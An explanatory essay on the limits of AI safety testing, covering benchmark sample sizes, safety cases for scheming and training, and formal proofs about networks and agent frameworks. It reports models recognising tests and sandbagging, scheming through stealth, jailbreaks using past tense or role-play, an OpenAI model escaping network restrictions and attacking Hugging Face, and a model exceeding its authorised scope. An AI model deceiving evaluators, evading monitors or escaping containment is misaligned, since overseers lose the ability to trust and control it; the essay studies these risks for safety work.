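Kaur checked whether eight suites of safety tests are large enough to detect an improvement. Suppose a new model does harm half as often as an old one, 0.5% of the time instead of 1%. The probability that a suite would show a statistically significant difference ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. It is 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts. To reach 80%, testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model.

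The suites do better at showing that a single model's harm rate is low. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to show a rate below 1% by the 5% standard, but none has the 2,995 needed to show a rate below 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass AdvBench without a failure 59.4% of the time, and StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73.1% of the time.

The audit covers only the suites' sizes. Kaur assumed the harm rates and applied the same ones to every suite, although the suites measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests used to check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. The results therefore do not rank the suites by quality.

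### Aircraft software

Safety engineers had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software decades earlier. In 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a required failure probability of one in a billion per 10-hour mission in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they run one copy, or 114 years if they run 10,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating the required rate with 95% confidence would take three times as long, without a single failure.

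Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could reach this level by repeatedly finding and fixing bugs. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. This is a problem for making a system extremely safe by patching the failures that tests reveal, because each patch makes the next failure take longer to appear. Every fix also creates a new program, and the old program's clean record applies to it only if the fix introduced no new bugs.

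Another idea for making software reliable was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But different teams may make the same mistakes. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing cannot easily rule out shared failures in very reliable software, because they may be too rare to observe. Developers who multiply the failure rates of several safeguards in an AI system also assume that the failures are independent.

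Testing can be practical if a system handles few inputs in real use and testers can run them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million if each input took a tenth of a second to test. They were concerned with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs per second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also concluded that nobody could validate such extreme requirements for complex software, even by combining tests with other evidence. They reaffirmed this conclusion in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheaper computing had made far larger tests possible, but then other doubts became more important, such as whether the test equipment worked properly and whether the program that judged the results was correct.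 The same is likely true of AI tests that use a million automatically written prompts and a language model as the grader.

Littlewood and Strigini objected when readers credited them with a universal limit on what tests can show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. If developers cannot demonstrate the required safety, they can leave the system unused or openly accept a weaker requirement. Littlewood and Strigini consider this a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

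### Test miles for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, makes a similar calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

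That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. The same fleet would need about 400 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

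Given these numbers, test driving cannot fully demonstrate safety before release. After release, a fleet of 10,000 cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in about six weeks, but the public would bear the risk of the test.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that this work mentions neither of the 1993 papers. He quotes Phil Koopman, who considers the work dated because researchers have since examined many other limits to such calculations. For example, the test miles would also have to be driven on roads and in weather and traffic similar to what the cars will meet in use.

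### Prompts that resemble one another

All of these calculations assume independent trials, but benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little evidence. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts are worth about 270 independent ones. With groups of 25 it is 3.4, and they are worth about 150. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 2% instead of 0.6%. This is only a rough guide, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the correlation for an exact bound.

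The estimated harm rate also depends on what counts as a trial. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Treating each prompt as a trial gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. If it counted a prompt when at least one response was harmful, then between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them. Most developers published even less. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

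### Test prompts and real requests

A clean record applies only to inputs like those in the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in the present tense but answers them in the past tense could pass a million present-tense tests, and a user could still exploit the weakness every time. Researchers have published attacks that get past a model's refusals by using the past tense, another language, a code or role-play.

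Kaur used two standard measures of text similarity to compare the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary use, which they were never meant to do, but they may be much closer to what attackers write. Kaur could not check this because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

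A low average failure rate is much less reassuring when users are searching for failures, because they don't choose their inputs at random. If one prompt in a million gets a harmful response, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a passenger jet, a language model may behave differently if its input looks like a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could then go undetected before release.

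How much this weakens a clean record depends on how the model recognises the test. Suppose a dangerous model would normally give harmful responses to 1% of prompts, but has a 90% chance of recognising each test prompt, independently of the others, and responds safely when it does. Its harm rate in the test is then 0.1%, so testers need 2,995 prompts instead of 299, which is much more work but still possible.

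Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the model recognises the whole test, perhaps from its format, and behaves well throughout. The probability that it passes is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.99ⁿ

which never falls below 0.3, however many prompts there are. If a safe model always passes, a clean record can lower the probability of danger from 50% to 23% but no further. Kaur gives a general version of this argument. If a model adopts a single strategy for the whole test, its responses together contain no more information about its safety than that strategy does.

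A larger benchmark does not help in this case, so testers have to make the test harder to recognise or find evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. A positive control may also mislead them. If the reference model shows its dangerous ability openly and the model under test hides the same ability, testers will overestimate their chance of finding it, and therefore the value of a clean result.

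## Safety arguments built on tests: Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Passing many tests does not show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Someone has to explain why the results matter for that use and what the tests may have missed. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries set out this explanation in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggested that developers of the most capable AI systems could do the same.

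### Claim, argument, evidence and challenge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is something, such as a test result, that establishes a fact, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

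Suppose an aircraft maker claims that bird strikes on the engines will not bring down its new two-engine plane. It argues that a damaged engine will contain its own broken parts and that the plane can land using the other one. To support this, it has fired birds into a running engine and flown the plane with one engine shut down. A reviewer asks about a flock that hits both engines. Firing more birds into a single engine would not answer this, because the argument itself assumes that the other engine still works. The maker has to show that the plane would survive or that such flocks are rare enough, or make a weaker claim.

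Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn a conclusion. They look for defeaters from the start of a system's development until it goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues say that aircraft are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash during tests.

### DeepMind's claim about scheming

An AI system is scheming if it secretly pursues aims that conflict with its developers' intentions. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They claimed that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming when DeepMind uses it internally. Because this claim is about the model's abilities, they did not have to prove that it has no hidden aims, which is harder.

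The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in. DeepMind supported the first premise with earlier research and its own analysis of how an attack might happen. It supported the second by testing the model on tasks that stand in for these abilities, and the model did not reliably show either.

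If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The model only has to lack one of the abilities, so testing for both can add a safety margin, but the margin shrinks if the same problem could make both sets of tests fail. Suppose that after the tests there is still a 10% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it has enough situational awareness. If these chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that it has both. But if the model could have either ability only by hiding both from the testers, the chance that it has both is 10%, and the second set of tests adds no protection.

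### The external review

In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reported on their review of this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, which aims for confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

The reviewers first read the case separately and listed their concerns. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments against parts of the original. They tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy because developers who write their own safety cases tend to look for reasons to believe them.

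They had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. "Internal deployment" might mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Google Search. The case also had no clear expiry condition, although developers have commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities DeepMind says the model lacks, such as situational awareness, which makes an AI product more useful.

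### How much stealth severe harm requires

DeepMind supported the first premise partly by comparing models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. Barrett and colleagues found no worked examples or data to support this argument and considered it an intuitive analogy.

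They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary checks without needing stealth.

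The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur could have done the same and escaped suspicion. But the CrowdStrike failure contradicts the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. A scheming model might likewise need to get only one bad change accepted, which may take far less stealth than the most skilled people have. Testing the model's stealth more thoroughly would not show how much stealth the harm requires.

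### Which objections more tests could meet

For the second premise, the reviewers weighed each set of results as they would using a likelihood ratio, but they gave no numbers because the estimates would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show either ability on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use, which the safety case depends on.

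Their first counter-case lists several reasons for this gap.

| Objection to the tests | Would more tests meet it? |
|---|---|
| The situational-awareness tests are narrow | Yes, if they cover other kinds of situation |
| The stealth tests are less independent than their number suggests | Yes, if the new tests are different enough |
| The system in use may have tools and accumulated context that the tested one lacked | Yes, once DeepMind specifies the system |
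| The model may have failed on purpose | Only if they can detect deliberate failure |
| The tests observe behaviour, but the claim is about missing abilities | Only in part |
| Behavioural tests alone cannot support a decision with so much at stake | No |

Sandbagging, or deliberate failure, is a particular problem here because a model that recognised a test and failed it on purpose would have the awareness the test is supposed to measure. DeepMind could check for sandbagging by training the model on similar tasks and seeing whether its score suddenly jumps, instead of adding more tests of the same kind, though a model might resist that training as well.

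However many tasks a model fails, it may also have an ability that the tasks didn't draw out. More varied tasks make this less likely but can't rule it out. Evidence from inside the model might help, or DeepMind could make a weaker claim, for example that the model has not shown the ability under specified conditions.

The last objection applies to every safety case that relies only on testing a model from the outside. Barrett and colleagues base it on experience in other industries, where product tests are never enough on their own because regulators and customers also want evidence about how the company works, such as how it finds hazards and responds to warnings. The amount of such evidence DeepMind needs depends on how widely it uses the model. The reviewers judged the stakes high partly because the model might run throughout Google. If only a small research group used the model, and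 it had little access to other systems, less evidence might be enough.

Another counter-case is that human oversight may fail. AI systems can work faster than employees and produce more than people can check, and many copies may make the same mistake. The people checking their work may also trust automated results too readily or stop paying attention after too many alerts.

DeepMind explained its main claim to the reviewers before they began, and it had a chance to comment on a draft of the review. Its best available defence is in the original paper, which lists several defeaters and acknowledges that they matter, but maintains that the case will hold in the near future. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they are acceptable. However, they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only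 as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They also praised its clear structure and published tests, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

### Listing hazards in advance

The reviewers also wanted a hazard analysis, which identifies the ways a system could cause harm and how serious each would be. The hazards in their own analysis included one model weakening safety systems and a later model exploiting the weakness, and models causing severe harm simply by being unreliable. Researchers disagree about how far anyone can identify AI hazards before they appear.

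Feakins and colleagues think established safety methods carry over to AI, so developers should identify hazards from the start, assess and control each risk, and decide how much risk is acceptable. They object that many AI safety cases treat a model as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at release. They also worry about "paper safety", where a safety case only approves a decision already made. The two hazardous events in their worked example are a model that only appears to be aligned and a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

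Lee and colleagues doubt that these methods are enough for AI. Classical safety cases assume that engineers designed the system to a precise specification and know how its parts can fail. Developers of large language models usually discover what a model can do after training it. The supplier may also update the model, so a company that uses it can't be sure it still has the version it assessed. Some tasks have no agreed correct answer, so developers can argue only that the model does no worse than whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to update safety cases continually as they discover new abilities and failures.

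The two groups also differ over a published template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. Lee and colleagues cite it as an example of how to make a safety argument coherent and explicit. Feakins and colleagues complain that it attaches evidence to a claim without an argument connecting them.

They may disagree less about hazards than they seem to. Developers can list a harm, such as an attack on another company's computers, without knowing what would lead a model to cause it. Feakins and colleagues are right that such a list is useful, because it guides both design and testing. Aircraft engineers can often trace a harm to particular parts and estimate how often each one fails, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a large neural network. A hazard list for an AI system, like a list of patches, therefore cannot show that developers have found every cause.

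### Safety documents before training

A model can also cause harm before its developer decides whether to release it. In July 2026, an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete a task. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it also postponed its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company added controls during training to discourage reward hacking, deception and attempts to get around safeguards.

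On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but the company called that standard "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because each level of capability brings new complexity. These guidelines, which The Indian Express dates to 29 September, also contain the company's advice on graders.

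A safety case for training, unlike one for deployment, cannot rely on tests of the finished model, because that model does not exist yet. Developers can test earlier versions and smaller runs, but they have to assume that the larger run will not produce a new kind of behaviour. OpenAI itself says they should expect new complexity. The documents therefore also have to cover containment and monitoring, which are meant to limit the damage if that assumption is wrong.

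*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, summarises the proposal's checks. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might undermine the case, OpenAI is to activate a plan for pausing all affected runs. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

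The guidelines also partly address deliberate deception in tests. OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise that they are in a test and setting thresholds that would block further progress. Tracking can expose the problem, but a model might recognise a test without showing it.

The dissenting author and the senior leaders all work for OpenAI, so these checks don't make the review independent. In November, the company named four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Depending on the assessment, evaluators may receive training data, source code and unfinished versions of models, and they can question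 the staff, which is far more access than DeepMind's reviewers had.

Outside evaluators may also learn something about how the company makes decisions, which DeepMind's reviewers considered essential. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and that the company puts growth ahead of safety. A test of a model's abilities could not show whether the second allegation is true.

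### Layers of protection and a withheld model

By November, OpenAI had described a system with four layers of protection and three stages of use. Models first run in isolated research environments, then employees use them for practical work, then outside users get access. A model needs a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls once a model has wider access. If one layer fails, another is supposed to prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone.

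OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access despite network restrictions, and according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research project has no shutdown mechanism of its own.

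That speed helps only after someone has noticed a problem. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Its teams then had up to 30 more minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. The layers may also fail together, because a model skilled enough to escape its isolation may also be able to avoid the monitors.

Bad test results are easier to act on than good ones. OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Failures in valid tests are enough to refute the claim that a model reliably stays within its limits, so OpenAI could withhold the model without knowing how often it would exceed its scope in real use or whether the tests covered every way it might do so. If the model had passed, OpenAI would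 still have needed reasons to believe that the tests would have caught a dangerous model and that its behaviour would carry over to real use.

A company that withholds a model or pauses its training also loses ground to its competitors, and OpenAI cited this disadvantage when it called for common standards on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a proposal for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

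## Proofs about a collision-avoidance network and an agent framework

The tests behind DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety arguments cover only the situations someone tried. A proof can cover every situation of a certain kind, but it requires a precise statement about a precisely described system. One group of researchers has proved such statements about small neural networks that guide a drone away from other aircraft. Another group has proved them about the software that carries out a language model's actions, without assuming that the model behaves well.

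### Forty-five small networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first used a lookup table of the best advisory for each combination of sensor readings, but the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaces the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that these networks give sensible advice.

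Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses among the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height.

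Engineers had previously tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those encounters were independent, resembled real ones and produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 500,000. But distances and angles vary continuously, so there are always untested inputs between the tested ones, and a network might give bad advice for some of them.

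### One property as inequalities

One of the properties is that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Let ρ (rho) be the distance in feet, θ (theta) the direction of the intruder and ψ (psi) its heading relative to the drone's, both in radians, and v_own and v_int the two speeds in feet per second. The property covers every input with

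1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800

−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06

ψ ≥ 3.10

v_own ≥ 980

v_int ≥ 960

To prove the property, a solver searches for a counterexample. This would be an input that satisfies all of these inequalities and for which

y_clear ≤ y_i

for each of the other four advisories i, where y is an advisory's score. If the solver establishes that there is no such input, the property holds.

The property is narrower than its verbal description. It does not cover an intruder 1,900 feet away, for example. At the distances and speeds it does cover, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and would meet in under a second if they were at the same height. The proof shows that the network does not classify this situation as clear, but it does not show that the recommended turn would prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues hope to combine their method with work on how the aircraft move.

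### Splitting cases on each unit

Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. A unit computes a weighted sum z of the values from the previous layer and outputs max(0, z), a function called a ReLU. If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z; if z is negative, it is inactive and outputs 0.

If each unit were fixed as active or inactive, every output would be a linear function of the inputs, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, could determine whether a counterexample exists. But 300 units can be active or inactive in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

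Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method to avoid most of these combinations. It starts with values that may violate some requirements and fixes the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only for units it has had to repair repeatedly.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two hidden units. From an input x, unit A computes max(0, x) and unit B computes max(0, −x). The output y is their sum. They ask whether any input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The solver proceeds as follows:

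1. It sets every value to 0. The output is too low, so it raises y to 0.5.
2. Since y must equal the sum of the two units, it raises the output of A to 0.5.
3. The weighted sum going into A is still 0, which is inconsistent with an output of 0.5, so it raises that sum to 0.5 too.
4. The sum going into A is just x, so x becomes 0.5. The sum going into B becomes −0.5, and B correctly outputs 0.

Everything is now consistent, so the answer is yes, for example at x = 0.5, and the solver did not have to split.

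Proving that something is impossible usually takes splits. Suppose x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that y never reaches 1.5. Each unit outputs between 0 and 1, so these ranges alone show only that y is at most 2. The solver therefore splits on A:

- If A is active, x is at least 0. Then −x is at most 0, so B outputs 0, and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If A is inactive, x is at most 0. Then −x is at least 0, so B passes it on, and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

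Every input falls under one of these cases, so y never reaches 1.5. Splitting on A also determined the state of B, which reduced four combinations to two. Similarly, in the much larger ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others. A few splits won't always settle the rest, however. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every network.

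### Which properties held

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on just one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Held on 41, undecided on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Held on all | 8 |
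| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, flying away: never "clear" | 42 | Held on all | 3 |
| 5. Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Held | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed | 11 |
| 9. Near intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held | 28 |
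| 10. Far intruder after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | Held | 6 |

Of 171 checks, 130 succeeded, 36 produced a counterexample and five ran out of time. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing in total.

Properties 2 and 8 failed. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour that violated property 2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the specification was stricter than necessary. For property 8, the solver found an input where the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Retraining changes a network's parameters, so any earlier proofs about it would no longer apply and someone would have to run the solver again.

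### Rounding errors

These proofs treat the network as a formula over exact real numbers, but computers usually round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. A computer that works from left to right in a common number format and rounds down gets 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can hold. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

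The solver also rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues regularly checked how much rounding error had built up, but they acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results and do not guarantee them.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that the problem is real. They developed an efficient search for counterexamples to a verifier's claims that small changes to certain inputs could not alter a trained network's answer, and they found some. *TAO* (2025) describes the problem more generally, as proofs over real numbers certifying networks that then fail on an actual computer. These papers do not show that any ACAS Xu property is false in practice, but the 2017 proofs do not rule it out.

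Jia and Rinard say verifiers should either model the rounding exactly or allow for the largest error it could cause. How much rounding matters depends on the margin between the highest output and the limit. In the example with two units, the output never exceeds 1 and the limit is 1.5, so rounding would have to add 0.5 to break the property. If the limit were only just above 1, a tiny error would be enough.

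Verifiers can also have bugs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 50 properties that researchers had deliberately made false, with counterexamples that are hard to find. One tool wrongly reported 12 of them as proved, and another wrongly reported 18. The tool that won the competition refuted all 50, though its developers had designed this test. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check, so that people would no longer have to trust most of the tool itself.

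### How large a network tools can handle

Verification has become much faster since 2017. In the 2025 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within a time limit of about two minutes per question. The winning tool also settled every question about a network 10,000 times as large.

| Network | Parameters | Questions settled by the winning tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
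| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Size is not the only factor. The questions about VGGNet16 concern small changes to the pixels of one image, sometimes to a single pixel, so a proof applies only to that image and slight variations of it. The competition's organisers also expect some questions to be hard, and the designers of the transformer test removed most questions that simple methods could settle.

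Language models are also transformers, but the transformers in the competition had only two or three layers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes the same vision transformers. Llama 3.3, the open model in one of the reward-hacking experiments, has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGGNet16 and about a million times as many as the vision transformers.

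Even with a fast enough verifier, someone would have to state mathematically what a language model should do. One set of test problems in the competition comes close to this, with the requirement that a chatbot recognise when a user asks whether it is a robot, however the user phrases the question. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The researchers rephrased each sentence in many ways, drew a box around the resulting numbers and asked whether the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The winning tool settled all 1,080 problems, including some about medical requests, and the answer was yes for 433. These proofs cover only the small network. They don't show that a new phrasing will fall inside the box, because that depends on the language model, which nobody verified.

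The ACAS Xu proofs are about a single piece of advice. Other tests in the competition address this limitation by combining a controller with a formula that describes how the controlled system moves, so a proof can show that the system stays safe indefinitely. The networks in these tests have at most 4,000 parameters, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

### Proving the software around the model

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove a result about the agent framework, the ordinary software that takes a model's output and acts on it, for example by opening a file or calling a tool. They leave the language model itself unverified. They compare this to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when the operators lose control, whatever the cause.

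The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A procedure with no body stands in for the AI model. It may return any action the framework's interface can express, and the proof has to hold for every such action. Programmers call this "havoc". The proof about the cleaning robot likewise held regardless of the rest of the robot's policy.

The theorem uses two descriptions of the framework, a simple one and a more detailed one. In both, each action leads to an event, which represents an effect on the outside world or the absence of one. A policy states which events are acceptable. The theorem has two premises:

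1. In the simple description, every step complies with the policy, whatever actions the AI chooses.
2. The two descriptions start in matching states. Every step in the detailed description matches a step in the simple one with the same action, and if the simple step complies, so does the detailed one.

It follows that every step in the detailed description complies, however the AI chooses its actions. Any run of the detailed framework starts in a state that matches the simple description's starting state. Each later step has a matching step in the simple description, after which the states still match, so the whole run has a counterpart there. That counterpart complies by the first premise, so the detailed run complies by the second.

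For example, suppose an agent may read files only in a project folder. If the AI asks for a file in that folder, the framework reads it. If the AI asks for any other file, the framework rejects the request. The framework starts without having read any files, and each step either reads a file inside the folder or reads nothing, so after any number of steps it has read no files outside the folder. This argument covers every sequence of requests, so it still holds if a more capable AI chooses its requests more cleverly.

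### What the PocketFlow proof covers

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a very small open framework whose interface has four kinds of action. They proved three things about the record of what an agent does:

- Every file it reads is in a designated workspace.
- Every tool it calls is on a list of permitted tools.
- The number of steps never exceeds a set limit.

They believe this is the first such proof for an agent framework. Dafny checked each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Checking the ACAS Xu properties took hours, largely because a neural network has many more cases to check than a short program with explicit rules.

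Language models wrote the specifications and the proofs. Dafny rejects a proof with an invalid step no matter who wrote it, but it can't check whether a specification expresses what people want.

The guarantee also depends on an assumption that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which means that every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the checked interface. If the agent can reach the network or the file system by another route, the theorem does not cover what the agent does there. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and reviewing the small amount of unverified code at the interface.

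They argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, because it depends only on whether the specification matches the running code. This is true of the theorem but less clearly true of effect exclusivity, because a missing safeguard that a weak model would never notice could matter a great deal with a stronger one. The Hugging Face incident also showed that isolation can fail.

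The theorem is also less useful when the interface allows broad actions. If one permitted action is to run any command on the computer, the framework permits almost everything. The PocketFlow policy checks which tool an agent calls but not what the agent does with it, so an agent could still use a permitted email tool to send a harmful email. A policy could also restrict the contents of each action, but someone would have to write those restrictions.

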